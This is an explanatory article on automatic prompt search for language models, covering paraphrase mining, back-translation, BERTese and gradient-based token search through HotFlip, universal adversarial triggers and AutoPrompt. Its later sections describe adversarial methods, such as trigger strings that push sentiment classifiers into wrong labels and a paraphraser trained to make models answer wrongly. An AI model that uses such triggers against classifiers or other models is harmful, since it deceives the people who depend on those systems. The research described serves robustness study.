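# Searching for prompts with gradients and paraphrases, and what changes when a language model can only be queried

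## Prompts, tokens and the search for a better prompt

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict which piece of text belongs at a given place. People steer it with a prompt, which is text, or vectors of numbers that stand in for text, placed before or around an input. The wording of a prompt can determine whether the model answers correctly, and people can seldom tell by reading two sensible wordings which will work better. Since about 2019, researchers have used algorithms that try many prompts and keep the one with the best results. This is called prompt search or automatic prompt optimization.

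Some of these algorithms paraphrase a prompt that a person wrote. Others need the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, to calculate which words would help most. The companies behind many of the strongest models keep the weights private and offer an API (application programming interface), through which customers send and receive text. Much of the later research concerns how to search for prompts with only this access.

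### From text to probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Much early prompt search was tested on BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Its tokenizer keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) gives the example of "lossless", which becomes "loss" and "##less", where the hash marks show that the second piece continues a word.

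Each token has an embedding, the vector of numbers by which the model represents it at its input. In *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, these vectors hold 768 numbers in the smaller version and 1,024 in the larger. Everything after that is arithmetic. Layer after layer of calculation turns the vectors at the input into vectors at the output, and a last step gives every token $w$ in the vocabulary a score $s_w$ for the place in question. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

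$$p(w) = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{s_v}}$$

So what comes out of BERT is a distribution over 30,000 candidates, and people usually take the most probable one as the answer.

Where the blank in a prompt can go depends on the model. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes models that predict the next word from the words before it from models, such as BERT, that fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides. A next-word model needs the blank at the end. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) calls a prompt with a blank in the middle a cloze prompt, and one where the whole input comes before the blank a prefix prompt.

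A loss is a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to the wanted one. The standard choice is the negative log probability of the correct token, $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the model gives to that token. The loss is 0 when this probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Running the model to get an output is called a forward pass. One way to find how the loss would change if one of the 768 numbers in an embedding were slightly larger is to change that number and run the model again, but doing this for every number would take 768 runs for a single token. A backward pass computes all the rates of change at once by working back from the loss to the input, applying the chain rule of calculus at each step. The result is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each input number or weight changes. In training, developers use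 the gradient to adjust the weights. Prompt search leaves the weights fixed, so searches that use gradients need only those for the input. Calculating these still involves every layer of the model, so whoever does it must have the weights.

### One fact in three wordings

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, queried BERT about DirectX, a Microsoft product, with three different prompts. The table shows BERT's two most probable answers to each prompt, with their log probabilities.

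| Prompt | Top answer | Runner-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DirectX is developed by ___ | Intel (−1.06) | Microsoft (−2.21) |
| DirectX is created by ___ | Microsoft (−2.23) | Intel (−2.30) |
| ___ released the DirectX | Microsoft (−1.77) | They (−2.43) |

Changing "developed" to "created" corrected the answer, apparently because it made Intel less probable. If these are natural logarithms, Microsoft had a probability of about 11% under both wordings, while Intel fell from 35% to 10%. Only the third prompt, whose pattern Jiang and colleagues took from sentences in Wikipedia, made the right answer noticeably more probable, at 17%.

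The problem is smaller in some newer, larger models than in BERT, at least for paraphrases. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered multiple-choice questions without changing the right answer, and measured how far accuracy fell under the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six benchmarks. Paraphrasing the question lowered accuracy by only 0.38 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, but by 5.66 for GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning. Typos, spacing changes and similar edits lowered it by 6.49 and 9.32 points, respectively. Both models have since had stronger successors. The paraphrase figures may be too low, because another language model wrote the paraphrases and, as Romanou and colleagues point out, could have made the questions easier by standardizing the language.

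Some of the sensitivity to prompt wording in earlier reports came from how researchers marked the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ran the model Gemma-2 on a set of science questions under 12 differently worded templates. When they marked it by comparing the log probabilities of the answer options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they let the model answer freely and had a second language model judge the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. A prompt search that used the first kind of marking could therefore gain dozens of points by finding a wording that merely gets answers into the expected form. Wording still made some difference, though. Human annotators checked a sample of questions across all six of the paper's benchmarks and found that the answers under the 12 templates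 were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions and mixed on the rest.

### The LAMA test

The first DirectX prompt follows a pattern from LAMA ("language model analysis"), the test Petroni and colleagues built to measure how many facts a model can supply without further training. Several experiments in later sections use LAMA.

Most facts in LAMA are triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). Each relation has a hand-written template, like "[S] was born in [O]". The experimenter fills in the subject, leaves the object blank, and checks whether the model's most probable word is the right one. The share of facts the model gets right is called precision at one, which here is the same as accuracy. Petroni and colleagues used only single-token objects, because filling a blank of several tokens involves extra settings that would make the comparison less clear.

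Prompt researchers use T-REx more than any other part of LAMA. It draws on the public database Wikidata and has 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each, about 34,000 in all. With the handwritten templates, the smaller BERT got 31.1% of the facts right and the larger one 32.3%. By comparison, always answering with the most common object for the relation, without any model, gets 22%. Jiang and colleagues note that for native language, more than half of the right answers are "French". The smaller BERT scored 68.0% on relations that pair each subject with exactly one object, like capitals and countries, but 24.7% on relations where a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects.

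A wrong answer in LAMA can mean two things: the model has no trace of the fact, or the template failed to bring it out. The larger BERT, given "JDK is developed by", ranked IBM, Intel, Microsoft, HP and Nokia above the correct Oracle, and nothing in that list reveals which of the two it was. Petroni and colleagues knew that other templates did better for some relations, and therefore called their scores a lower bound on what the models know. Jiang and colleagues took up prompt search in order to raise that bound. (A right answer has its own ambiguity. As Petroni and colleagues admit, BERT may have picked up only that two names often occur together.)

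### The search problem

Take a set of $n$ labelled examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct output $y_i$. Let $p$ be a prompt, $\mathcal{P}$ the set of prompts under consideration, and $\theta$ the model's weights. The searcher wants

$$p^* = \underset{p \in \mathcal{P}}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(p, x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta(p, x_i)$ is the model's output when it gets the input together with the prompt, and $L$ is the loss. In words: find the prompt with the lowest average loss over the examples, and leave $\theta$ alone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, write the same problem with a measure of success to maximize in place of a loss to minimize. They let $\mathcal{P}$ contain strings of real tokens (hard prompts), freely trained vectors that need not match any token (soft prompts), or mixtures of the two.

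In LAMA, each relation is a separate search problem. For "developed by", the inputs are products, the outputs are companies, and $p$ is the wording that joins them. Sentiment classification can be set up the same way, with one extra step. Liu and colleagues take the review "I love this movie." and append "Overall, it was a ___ movie." The searcher then has to decide which words in the blank count as which sentiment, for instance "good" and "fantastic" as positive, and can add up the probabilities of the words for each sentiment.

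Because $\theta$ is fixed, the search produces only a prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, considers this a drawback because the search has to start over for every new task. The formula also takes an average, so the prompt it selects may work poorly for many individual inputs. In Sadrieh's experiments with four models, a single template was rarely the best or the worst throughout, and on average 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the pairing of a particular wording with a particular example, which no single $p^*$ can remove.

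As for the size of $\mathcal{P}$: with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a prompt of five tokens can take

$$30{,}000^5 \approx 2.4 \times 10^{22}$$

different forms. A computer that scored a million prompts per second would need about 770 million years to get through them, and a sixth token multiplies the time by 30,000. Most of these strings are gibberish, of course, but throwing out the gibberish would help less than it seems to, because some of the prompts that work best turn out to be gibberish.

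Trying every small change to a prompt also takes a lot of computation. A five-token prompt has about 150,000 neighbours that differ from it in one token. If the searcher tests each on 1,000 facts, a single round takes 150 million forward passes. Tokens also have no order that would let the searcher move a little way from "developed" towards "created" and check whether the results improve. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) covers methods that use a rule of thumb to decide which prompts to try, rather than trying them all.

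### Proposing and scoring

Every method for finding a prompt has to propose candidates and score them. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar scheme, with a pool of candidates, an evaluation of each, and a strategy for growing the pool from the better ones. Separating proposing from scoring is useful because methods that look very different often differ in only one of the two.

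The DirectX prompts show that the choice of measure can matter when scoring prompts. "Created" scores 1 on accuracy and "developed" scores 0, but "created" has a slightly worse loss, 2.23 against 2.21, because the model gives "Microsoft" a slightly lower probability. Accuracy records only whether the right token came first, so it can stay flat while a prompt improves and then jump. The loss changes with every small change in the right token's probability, which makes it a better guide during a search, but computing it requires access to the model's probabilities.

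Scoring also requires a score set, the labelled examples on which the searcher compares candidate prompts. If the set is small, a bad prompt can score well by chance. If 1,000 prompts for a two-way sentiment task are each no better than a coin toss, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten examples right, so the searcher should expect about one perfect score by luck. This is why careful experimenters measure the winner again on examples not used in the search. Jiang and colleagues collected facts that did not overlap with LAMA's and used them to choose their prompts.

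Proposing prompts and scoring them may require different access to the model. Jiang and colleagues made paraphrases by machine translation into German and back, which required nothing from BERT, and then scored each one by BERT's top answers. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) searched for trigger tokens, which are added to every input of a task to bring about a wanted prediction. They used the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for a token, which took about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, and then scored the shortlist with ordinary forward passes. More recently, in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), a language model received the current prompt with examples it had failed on and wrote revised versions, which were then selected by their accuracy on separate examples.

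| Method | Source of new prompts | Needed for proposing | Score | Needed for scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase (Jiang and colleagues) | Translation software | Nothing from the model | Accuracy | Top answer |
| Trigger tokens (Shin and colleagues) | Gradient at the prompt's tokens | Weights | Probability of the correct label | Probabilities |
| Rewriting (*A Cross-Domain Evaluation*) | A language model, given the failures | Output text | Accuracy | Output text |

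Of the three methods, only Shin and colleagues' trigger-token search needs the model's weights, and only to propose candidates. Someone without the weights could still score candidates if the model's owner provides probabilities, but would need another source of candidates.

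## Searching by paraphrase

Jiang and colleagues tried to raise BERT's LAMA scores by finding better ways to phrase each relation, without changing the model. They gathered candidate prompts from Wikipedia and translation software, tested each one on BERT, and then either kept the best or combined several.

### Collecting candidates

Mining starts from known pairs of subject and object, such as Barack Obama and Hawaii for "born in". Jiang and colleagues searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both names, assuming that such a sentence probably states the relation. They kept the words between the names, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives the prompt "[S] was born in [O]".

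This fails for "The capital of France is Paris", where the key word, "capital", comes before both names. For such cases they used a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence depend on which others. They traced the shortest chain of dependencies from subject to object and kept everything from the chain's leftmost word to its rightmost, which here gives "capital of [S] is [O]".

Mining needs no handwritten prompt, but it picks up a lot of noise, because two names can appear in the same sentence for many reasons. The pattern "[S], [O]", for example, is frequent but doesn't indicate the relation. Jiang and colleagues discarded prompts longer than ten words and prompts containing only punctuation and very common words. They kept the 40 most frequent remaining prompts for each relation.

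Their other source was back-translation, which rewords a prompt by translating it into another language and back. The software produced seven German versions of a starting prompt and then seven English versions of each German one, so 7 × 7 = 49 candidates. Jiang and colleagues ranked these by round-trip probability:

$$P(\text{German version} \mid \text{starting prompt}) \times P(\text{candidate} \mid \text{German version})$$

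Translating a prompt into German and back into English can turn "[S] shares a border with [O]" into "[S] has a common border with [O]" or "[S] adjoins [O]". Each candidate's score is the product of the probabilities that the translation software gives the two steps. If the German version has a probability of 0.3 and the English rendering of it has 0.2, the candidate scores 0.06. The method kept up to 40 candidates per relation. The ranking favours faithful translations, which may or may not be good prompts for BERT.

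### Choosing one prompt or weighting several

Jiang and colleagues compared the candidate prompts on about 950 facts per relation. The simplest method is to pick the most accurate prompt on those facts.

But BERT may have met one fact in one phrasing during training and another fact in a different one, so Jiang and colleagues also combined prompts. For a subject $x$ and a possible answer $y$, they added up the log probabilities under the prompts $t_1, \dots, t_T$, each with a weight $w_i$:

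$$s(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i \log P(y \mid x, t_i)$$

A softmax over $s$ then gives the combined probabilities. Working with logarithms penalizes an answer that any one prompt makes very unlikely. Suppose two equally weighted prompts give one answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, and both give another answer 0.1. The first answer ranks higher with a plain average, 0.25 to 0.1, but the second ranks higher with logarithms, 0.1 to 0.02.

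One version gives the few best prompts equal weights. In the other, an optimizer adjusts the weights for each relation to maximize the probability of the correct objects in the score set. For the relation between a product and its manufacturer, "[O] introduced the [S]" received a weight of 0.59, "[O] announced the [S]" 0.29 and "[S] attributed to the [O]" 0.11. With this combination, the share of facts the model got right was 7.0 percentage points higher than with the best prompt alone.

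### Results on 41 relations

The table gives accuracy on LAMA's T-REx facts, averaged over the 41 relations, for the smaller BERT (BERT-base) and the larger one (BERT-large).

| Candidates | Base, best prompt | Base, learned weights | Large, best prompt | Large, learned weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten prompt only | 31.1% | – | 32.3% | – |
| Mined | 31.4% | 38.9% | 37.0% | 43.7% |
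| Mined and handwritten | 31.6% | 39.6% | 39.4% | 43.9% |
| Paraphrases of the best mined prompt | 32.7% | 36.2% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Paraphrases of the handwritten prompt | 34.1% | 37.3% | 35.9% | 38.8% |

With one prompt per relation, BERT-base did best with paraphrases of the handwritten prompt, which raised accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%. BERT-large did best when the searcher could choose between mined and handwritten prompts, which raised accuracy from 32.3% to 39.4%. When several prompts were combined with learned weights, mined prompts beat paraphrases on both models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because mined prompts differ more from one another, so some can work where others fail. This variety also makes the weights matter more, since some mined prompts are bad.

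Some of the winning mined prompts do not mean the same thing as the prompts they replaced. "[S] who converted to [O]" scored 60.0 points higher than "[S] is affiliated with the [O] religion", though most religious people never converted. The search selects prompts for right answers and does not check their meaning. Changing a single word could also matter a great deal even when the meaning stayed the same. For the position an athlete plays, changing "plays in" to "plays at" in "[S] plays in [O] position" gained 23.2 points. For a work's country of origin, changing "was created" to "was made" gained 10.8 points, and changing it to "is created" gained 10.0.

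Because a few objects dominate some relations, Jiang and colleagues also computed accuracy separately for each distinct object and averaged the results, so that "French" counts no more than any other language. On this stricter measure, the handwritten prompts and the best single prompts from the search both scored 22.8% on BERT-base. The three points gained on the ordinary measure must therefore have come mainly from facts with common objects. Learned weights raised BERT-base's stricter score to 26.6%, and the best single prompts raised BERT-large's from 25.7% to 28.1%.

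Even with the learned weights, BERT-base reaches only 39.6%, against 52.6% if a fact counts as right whenever at least one of the mined or handwritten prompts produces the correct answer. Some of that difference is luck, since dozens of guesses at a person's native language will sometimes include the right one. But it also fits Sadrieh's finding that in newer models the best wording depends heavily on the individual example, because weights fixed for a whole relation cannot adapt to each example.

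### Gradients tried and dropped

Jiang and colleagues also tried to tailor prompts to BERT directly by searching for the wording that gives the right objects the highest probability. They first used gradients to guide the search, but in preliminary experiments this was unstable and often produced unnatural English. They give no figures for these experiments.

They turned instead to hill climbing, which improves a prompt by one small change at a time. The search starts with a mined or handwritten prompt. For each training fact, it fills in the subject and object, hides the prompt's first token, and has BERT predict that token. It averages the predictions over all the facts and inserts the most probable token. It then does the same for each remaining token, from left to right, and repeats the whole process until the prompt stops changing. The search needs only forward passes.

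On the test facts, hill climbing lowered the accuracy of the best single prompt from 31.9% to 30.2% and that of the weighted set from 38.1% to 37.5%, but it raised the share of facts that at least one prompt got right from 47.9% to 50.8%. Jiang and colleagues left it out of their final method, and they suspect that some of the new prompts fit the training facts too closely. The replacement rule may also have contributed to the lower accuracy, because it picks the token that best fits a sentence already containing the answer, which need not be the token that makes the answer easiest to predict.

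### What the search needs from the queried model

This kind of search is still possible when a model can only be queried, because the candidate prompts come from Wikipedia and a separate translation model. Today a language model can write the paraphrases. But according to *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), models that write variations of a prompt cannot predict which will work best, so someone still has to test them.

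Picking the most accurate prompt requires only the model's answers, but it takes many queries. Testing forty prompts on 950 facts takes 38,000 queries for one relation, or about 1.6 million for all 41. That is a lot to pay for through an API, but far fewer than the 150 million needed for a single round of one-token changes. Scoring the prompts on fewer facts would reduce the number of queries, but it would also make it more likely that the top prompt scored highest by chance.

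Weighting needs more than the answers, since the formula for $s(y)$ contains log probabilities. Learning the weights also involves a gradient, which may sound as if it required the model's own weights. It doesn't. If $y^*$ is the correct object and $P(v)$ the combined probability of token $v$, the loss $-\log P(y^*)$ changes with the weight $w_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log P(v \mid x, t_i) \;-\; \log P(y^* \mid x, t_i)$$

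Every quantity on the right comes from log probabilities that the model returns in ordinary forward passes. The optimizer also has to keep the weights positive and make them add up to one, but that involves only the weights. The searcher can therefore query the model once, store the numbers, and tune the weights on a laptop. But the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so if an API returns log probabilities for only a few top tokens, the searcher can only approximate it.

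The position of the blank is a more practical obstacle. A prompt like "[O] introduced the [S]" puts the blank at the front, which suits BERT but not a next-word model. The searcher would first have to turn the prompt into a question or an instruction. This obstacle comes from the type of model and would remain even if the weights were public.

Some methods that look like paraphrasing do need the model's weights. In *BERTese*, Haviv, Berant and Globerson (2021) trained one BERT, the rewriter, to reword queries for a second BERT, which answered them and stayed fixed throughout. The rewriter produces a vector for each position in the query. When the rewriter is in use, each vector is replaced by the nearest embedding of a real token, so the new query is text.

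The rewriter can't be trained through that last step. Moving a vector slightly usually leaves the nearest token the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Haviv and colleagues therefore skipped the step during training and added a penalty for vectors far from any real embedding. They added another penalty to encourage the rewriter to leave exactly one blank for the answer. The main loss was the usual one for the correct answer. Training the rewriter on it takes a backward pass through the answering BERT, so BERTese needs that model's weights, even though it never changes them.

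With one rewritten query per fact, BERTese reached 38.3% on the same test, against 34.1% for the best single prompts of Jiang and colleagues. Their weighted set of prompts scored slightly higher, at 39.6%, but it has to query BERT many times for each fact. Training BERT itself on the same facts gave 36%. Without the two penalties, BERTese's accuracy fell to 25.3%, worse than with the handwritten prompts. Most of the successful rewrites that Haviv and colleagues show are small, such as "airfield" to "airport" or "was" to "is". In one case the rewriter replaced the beginning of a musician's name with a marker that BERT uses to separate passages, and the answer became correct.

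A rewriter can also learn without a backward pass through the queried model. Haviv and colleagues mention a 2017 system by Buck and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a network to reword questions. The network tried different rewordings and was rewarded according to how accurately a question-answering system, treated as a black box, answered them. More recently, in *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to paraphrase factual questions in a similar way. It wrote several paraphrases of each question, another model answered them, and a judge model graded the answers. The gradients ran only through the paraphraser. Yu and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so they rewarded paraphrases that kept the meaning but led to wrong answers. Rewarding correct answers instead would make the same procedure search for helpful wordings.

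### How sensitive current models are to paraphrase

The gains that Jiang and colleagues found with BERT may not carry over to larger, newer models. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1, on factual and mathematical questions. They generated several paraphrases of each question and discarded any that stayed too close to the original wording or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. Human annotators agreed in 92–98% of sampled cases that the question was still the same. Paraphrasing typically changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points, and it usually lowered accuracy on the mathematical questions.

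Individual answers change more than the averages show. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% with the original wording and 89.7% on average over all wordings, but its results conflicted on 15% of the problems. In the worst case among the 13 models, results conflicted on 47% of the questions. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) describes the same pattern in four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing changed 8–23% of their answers but had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

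These figures are consistent with the finding of Hua and colleagues that much reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. Flexible marking removes the huge swings but leaves a moderate amount of real instability. Both teams tested GPT-4.1-mini on the factual benchmark SimpleQA. Hua and colleagues changed the template around the question, and human annotators found a mixture of right and wrong answers on 12% of 50 questions. Faghih and colleagues reworded the question itself and found conflicting results on 18% of questions, but they also counted a switch between a wrong answer and no answer as a conflict.

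The benefit of searching for one good prompt for a whole task depends on how far the best wording beats the original, which can be estimated from results by Romanou and colleagues. They had a language model paraphrase questions in three ways: by changing words, by changing sentence structure, or freely. Averaged over their six benchmarks, the best of the three beat the original wording by 3.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by less than 0.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5, and not at all for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Three styles are far fewer than 40 candidates, so a real search might find a larger gain, but the room for improvement seems to be much smaller in strong models.

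Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found even less room for a better prompt to help on the American law school admission test. Ku gave eight reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering) three different prompts: a bare question, a detailed method with an expert persona, and an instruction to reply with a letter only. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% with all three, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%, though models that accurate can hardly gain from any prompt.

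Ku's results also show how a small score set can mislead a search. On a separate test of 77 questions, one small model scored 53.2% with the bare question and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt, a gain of about 17 points. The gain disappeared on the 1,037 questions, where the model scored 63.2% with the bare question and 62.7% with the letter-only prompt.

Models make many more mistakes on paraphrases chosen to cause errors than on ordinary ones. Yu and colleagues used their trained paraphraser to reword factual questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly. On one benchmark, GPT-5 got about 10% wrong after one paraphrase, and 26% wrong on at least one of five paraphrases. For the small open model Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40% and 87%. Starting from correctly answered questions inflates these numbers somewhat, because some of the original answers will have been lucky.

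The newest models still sometimes fail on easy tasks, though wording is only part of the reason. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models elementary problems in groups of four close variants. The variants rename things or reorder clauses and can have different answers, so they are not strict paraphrases. The top five models got 96–98% right on single attempts. Their average fell to 85.8% when a group counted as correct only if the model solved all four variants on all four attempts. If each attempt failed independently 3% of the time, only about 61% of groups would pass all 16 attempts, so the failures must cluster on particular problems. Kelly and colleagues also picked problems that at least one earlier model had failed, which makes the models look less reliable than they would on elementary problems in general.

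If different wordings succeed on different questions, combining them should help, as it did for BERT. When a model returns only text, the obvious substitute for weighted log probabilities is a vote. Faghih and colleagues graded the answers to all wordings of a question and took the most common grade. GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed, going from 38.3% to 38.4% on SimpleQA and from 94.0% to 93.6% on the school problems. However, they did not select their paraphrases for accuracy and counted them all equally, whereas Jiang and colleagues got their largest gains from learned weights.

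Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase each question themselves before answering it. Six of seven models gave more correct answers on a sample from SimpleQA, with GPT-4.1 rising from 39.4% to 41.8%. But several mainly guessed more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so a smaller share of the answers it gave were right.

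## Searching with gradients over tokens

Jiang and colleagues could only choose among wordings supplied by Wikipedia or a translation program. The gradient is another source of candidates. For any position in a prompt, it estimates how much each token in the vocabulary would raise or lower the loss if placed there. Researchers first used this estimate to cause errors in text classifiers, and later to find better prompts for language models.

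### Estimating the effect of a swap

Pick one token in a prompt and call its embedding $e_{\text{old}}$. If the weights, the input and all the other tokens stay fixed, the loss depends only on this one vector. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at $e_{\text{old}}$. For a vector $e$ close by, calculus gives the first-order approximation

$$L(e) \approx L(e_{\text{old}}) + (e - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot g$$

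where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Putting in the embedding of another token gives the estimated change in loss from the swap:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot g$$

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, applied this idea to text, though they wrote it differently. They represented each token by a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ subtracts 1 at one place and adds 1 at another, so the estimated change is

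$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}$$

The two formulas agree. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on visualizing the internal features of language models, explains that looking up a token's embedding is the same as multiplying its one-hot vector by the table of all embeddings. By the chain rule, $\partial L / \partial x_b = e_b \cdot g$, so $\partial L / \partial x_b - \partial L / \partial x_a = (e_b - e_a) \cdot g$.

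The estimate takes little compute because $g$ does not depend on the new token. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position of the prompt, and each candidate then needs only a dot product. For BERT, ranking the whole vocabulary at one position takes 30,000 × 768, or about 23 million, multiplications. Shin and colleagues point out that this equals the work in the model's last step, where it scores every token for the blank. Testing the same tokens directly would take 30,000 forward passes.

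### A worked example

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, that the current token's embedding is (0.2, 0.5), that the loss is 1.5 and that the gradient is (2, −1). For candidate A, with embedding (−0.4, 0.3), the estimate is

$$(-0.4 - 0.2) \times 2 + (0.3 - 0.5) \times (-1) = -1.2 + 0.2 = -1.0$$

For candidate B, with embedding (0.1, 0.9), it is

$$(0.1 - 0.2) \times 2 + (0.9 - 0.5) \times (-1) = -0.2 - 0.4 = -0.6$$

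The estimate therefore ranks A first. Now suppose that the searcher runs the model with each candidate in place and finds these losses:

| Candidate | Predicted change | Predicted loss | True loss | True change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Both swaps help, but B helps more, so the estimate ranked them in the wrong order. The formula assumes the loss changes linearly, but the real loss curves, so the approximation is reliable only for small steps. Tokens are discrete points, and a useful one may not lie close to the current one. Here A is 0.63 away from the current embedding and its estimate is off by 0.8, while B is 0.41 away and its estimate is off by 0.1.

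For this reason, trigger searches use the estimate only to make a shortlist, then re-score the shortlisted tokens with forward passes. If A and B are both on the list, two forward passes are enough to find that B is better. Re-scoring can't help if the estimate ranked a good token too low to make the list, so a longer list is less likely to miss good tokens but takes more forward passes.

The estimate also assumes that the rest of the prompt stays the same. Replacing the third token changes the gradient at the fourth, so the old ranking for that position is out of date. Most methods therefore change one token at a time and recompute the gradient before the next change.

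### From single letters to universal triggers

Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for small edits that would make a classifier fail, choosing the swap with the largest predicted increase in loss. Their main classifier read news reports character by character and sorted them into four topics. In a report on the hundredth birthday of the South African township of Soweto, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the predicted topic from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%.

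When one edit was not enough, Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search, which extends several partly edited versions of a text with promising edits and keeps only the best few for the next round. The program recomputed the gradient for each version it kept. When it could change up to 10% of the characters, it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than nine texts in ten. They also added edited texts to the classifier's training data, which lowered its error rate on unedited news from 8.3% to 7.7%.

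Swapping whole words was harder. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review should change the classifier's answer, so a changed answer doesn't reveal a mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed swaps only between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and did not replace very common words. With these limits, they found only 41 successful edits of one or two words, covering 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

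Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, avoided this restriction by leaving the input as it was and adding new words in front of it. They also looked for words that would work on any input, which meant that one swap had to be judged on many examples. For a batch of $m$ examples with losses $L_1, \dots, L_m$, they picked replacements for the trigger token with embedding $e_j$ by

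$$\underset{e'}{\arg\min}\ (e' - e_j) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_j} L_i$$

The sum on the right is the average gradient. Averaging the gradients first gives the same ranking as estimating every swap on every example and averaging the estimates, but it needs only one dot product per candidate token.

For sentiment, Wallace and colleagues used a small classifier trained on film reviews. To turn positive predictions negative, they put "the the the" in front of a batch of positive reviews and computed the loss with "negative" as the target label. The program then worked through the three words from left to right. For each word, it tried the most promising replacements, ran the classifier on the resulting sequences, and kept the sequences with the lowest loss. With settings like their examples, 20 replacements for each of 5 retained sequences, this means scoring 100 sequences per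 position.

Wallace and colleagues searched for trigger words that would make a sentiment classifier fail. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. They excluded words in a sentiment dictionary, since a trigger like "amazing" would be unsurprising. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further. One word brought accuracy on positive reviews down to 46%, and ten words brought it down to 13%. Triggers found on one model often worked on others, too.

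Wallace and colleagues found that computing time was best used for re-scoring more candidates per position. This greatly improved the triggers, as one would expect if the gradient often misorders the best tokens. Beam search added little or nothing for classification, but it helped a lot when the target was a model that answers questions about a passage. They also tried moving the embedding a small step down the gradient and then picking the nearest real token, which worked but took longer to converge.

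### AutoPrompt step by step

If one trigger can reliably produce a wrong label, another might reliably produce the right one. Shin and colleagues, two of whom had worked on universal triggers, built AutoPrompt on this idea. They left the released versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a larger model of the same kind, unchanged and searched for tokens that would make the models perform a task.

The user first chooses a template, which fixes where the input, the trigger tokens and the blank go. Shin and colleagues put the review first for sentiment, then three to six trigger tokens, then the blank; for LAMA, the subject comes first, then five or seven trigger tokens, then the blank for the object. Every trigger token starts as the model's mask token, which stands for a hidden word, so the search needs no handwritten wording.

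When the task is to retrieve a fact, the right answer is itself a token. For sentiment, AutoPrompt has to choose label tokens, the words in the blank that count as positive or negative. It chooses them in two stages. First, it trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the vector $h$ that the model computes at the blank. The classifier learns a vector $c_y$ for each label $y$ and scores the label by $c_y \cdot h$ plus a constant.

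The second stage relies on the language model scoring tokens in a similar way, by $w_{\text{out}} \cdot h$, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the output vector the model stores for token $w$. AutoPrompt feeds each $w_{\text{out}}$ into the classifier in place of $h$. Tokens that score high for "positive" have output vectors pointing in much the same direction as the "positive" vector, so the model tends to give them higher scores in the blank when the review is positive. AutoPrompt keeps the few best tokens for each label. One set for positive reviews was "partnership", "extraordinary" and the word piece "##bla", and the set for negative reviews was "worse", "persisted" and "unconstitutional".

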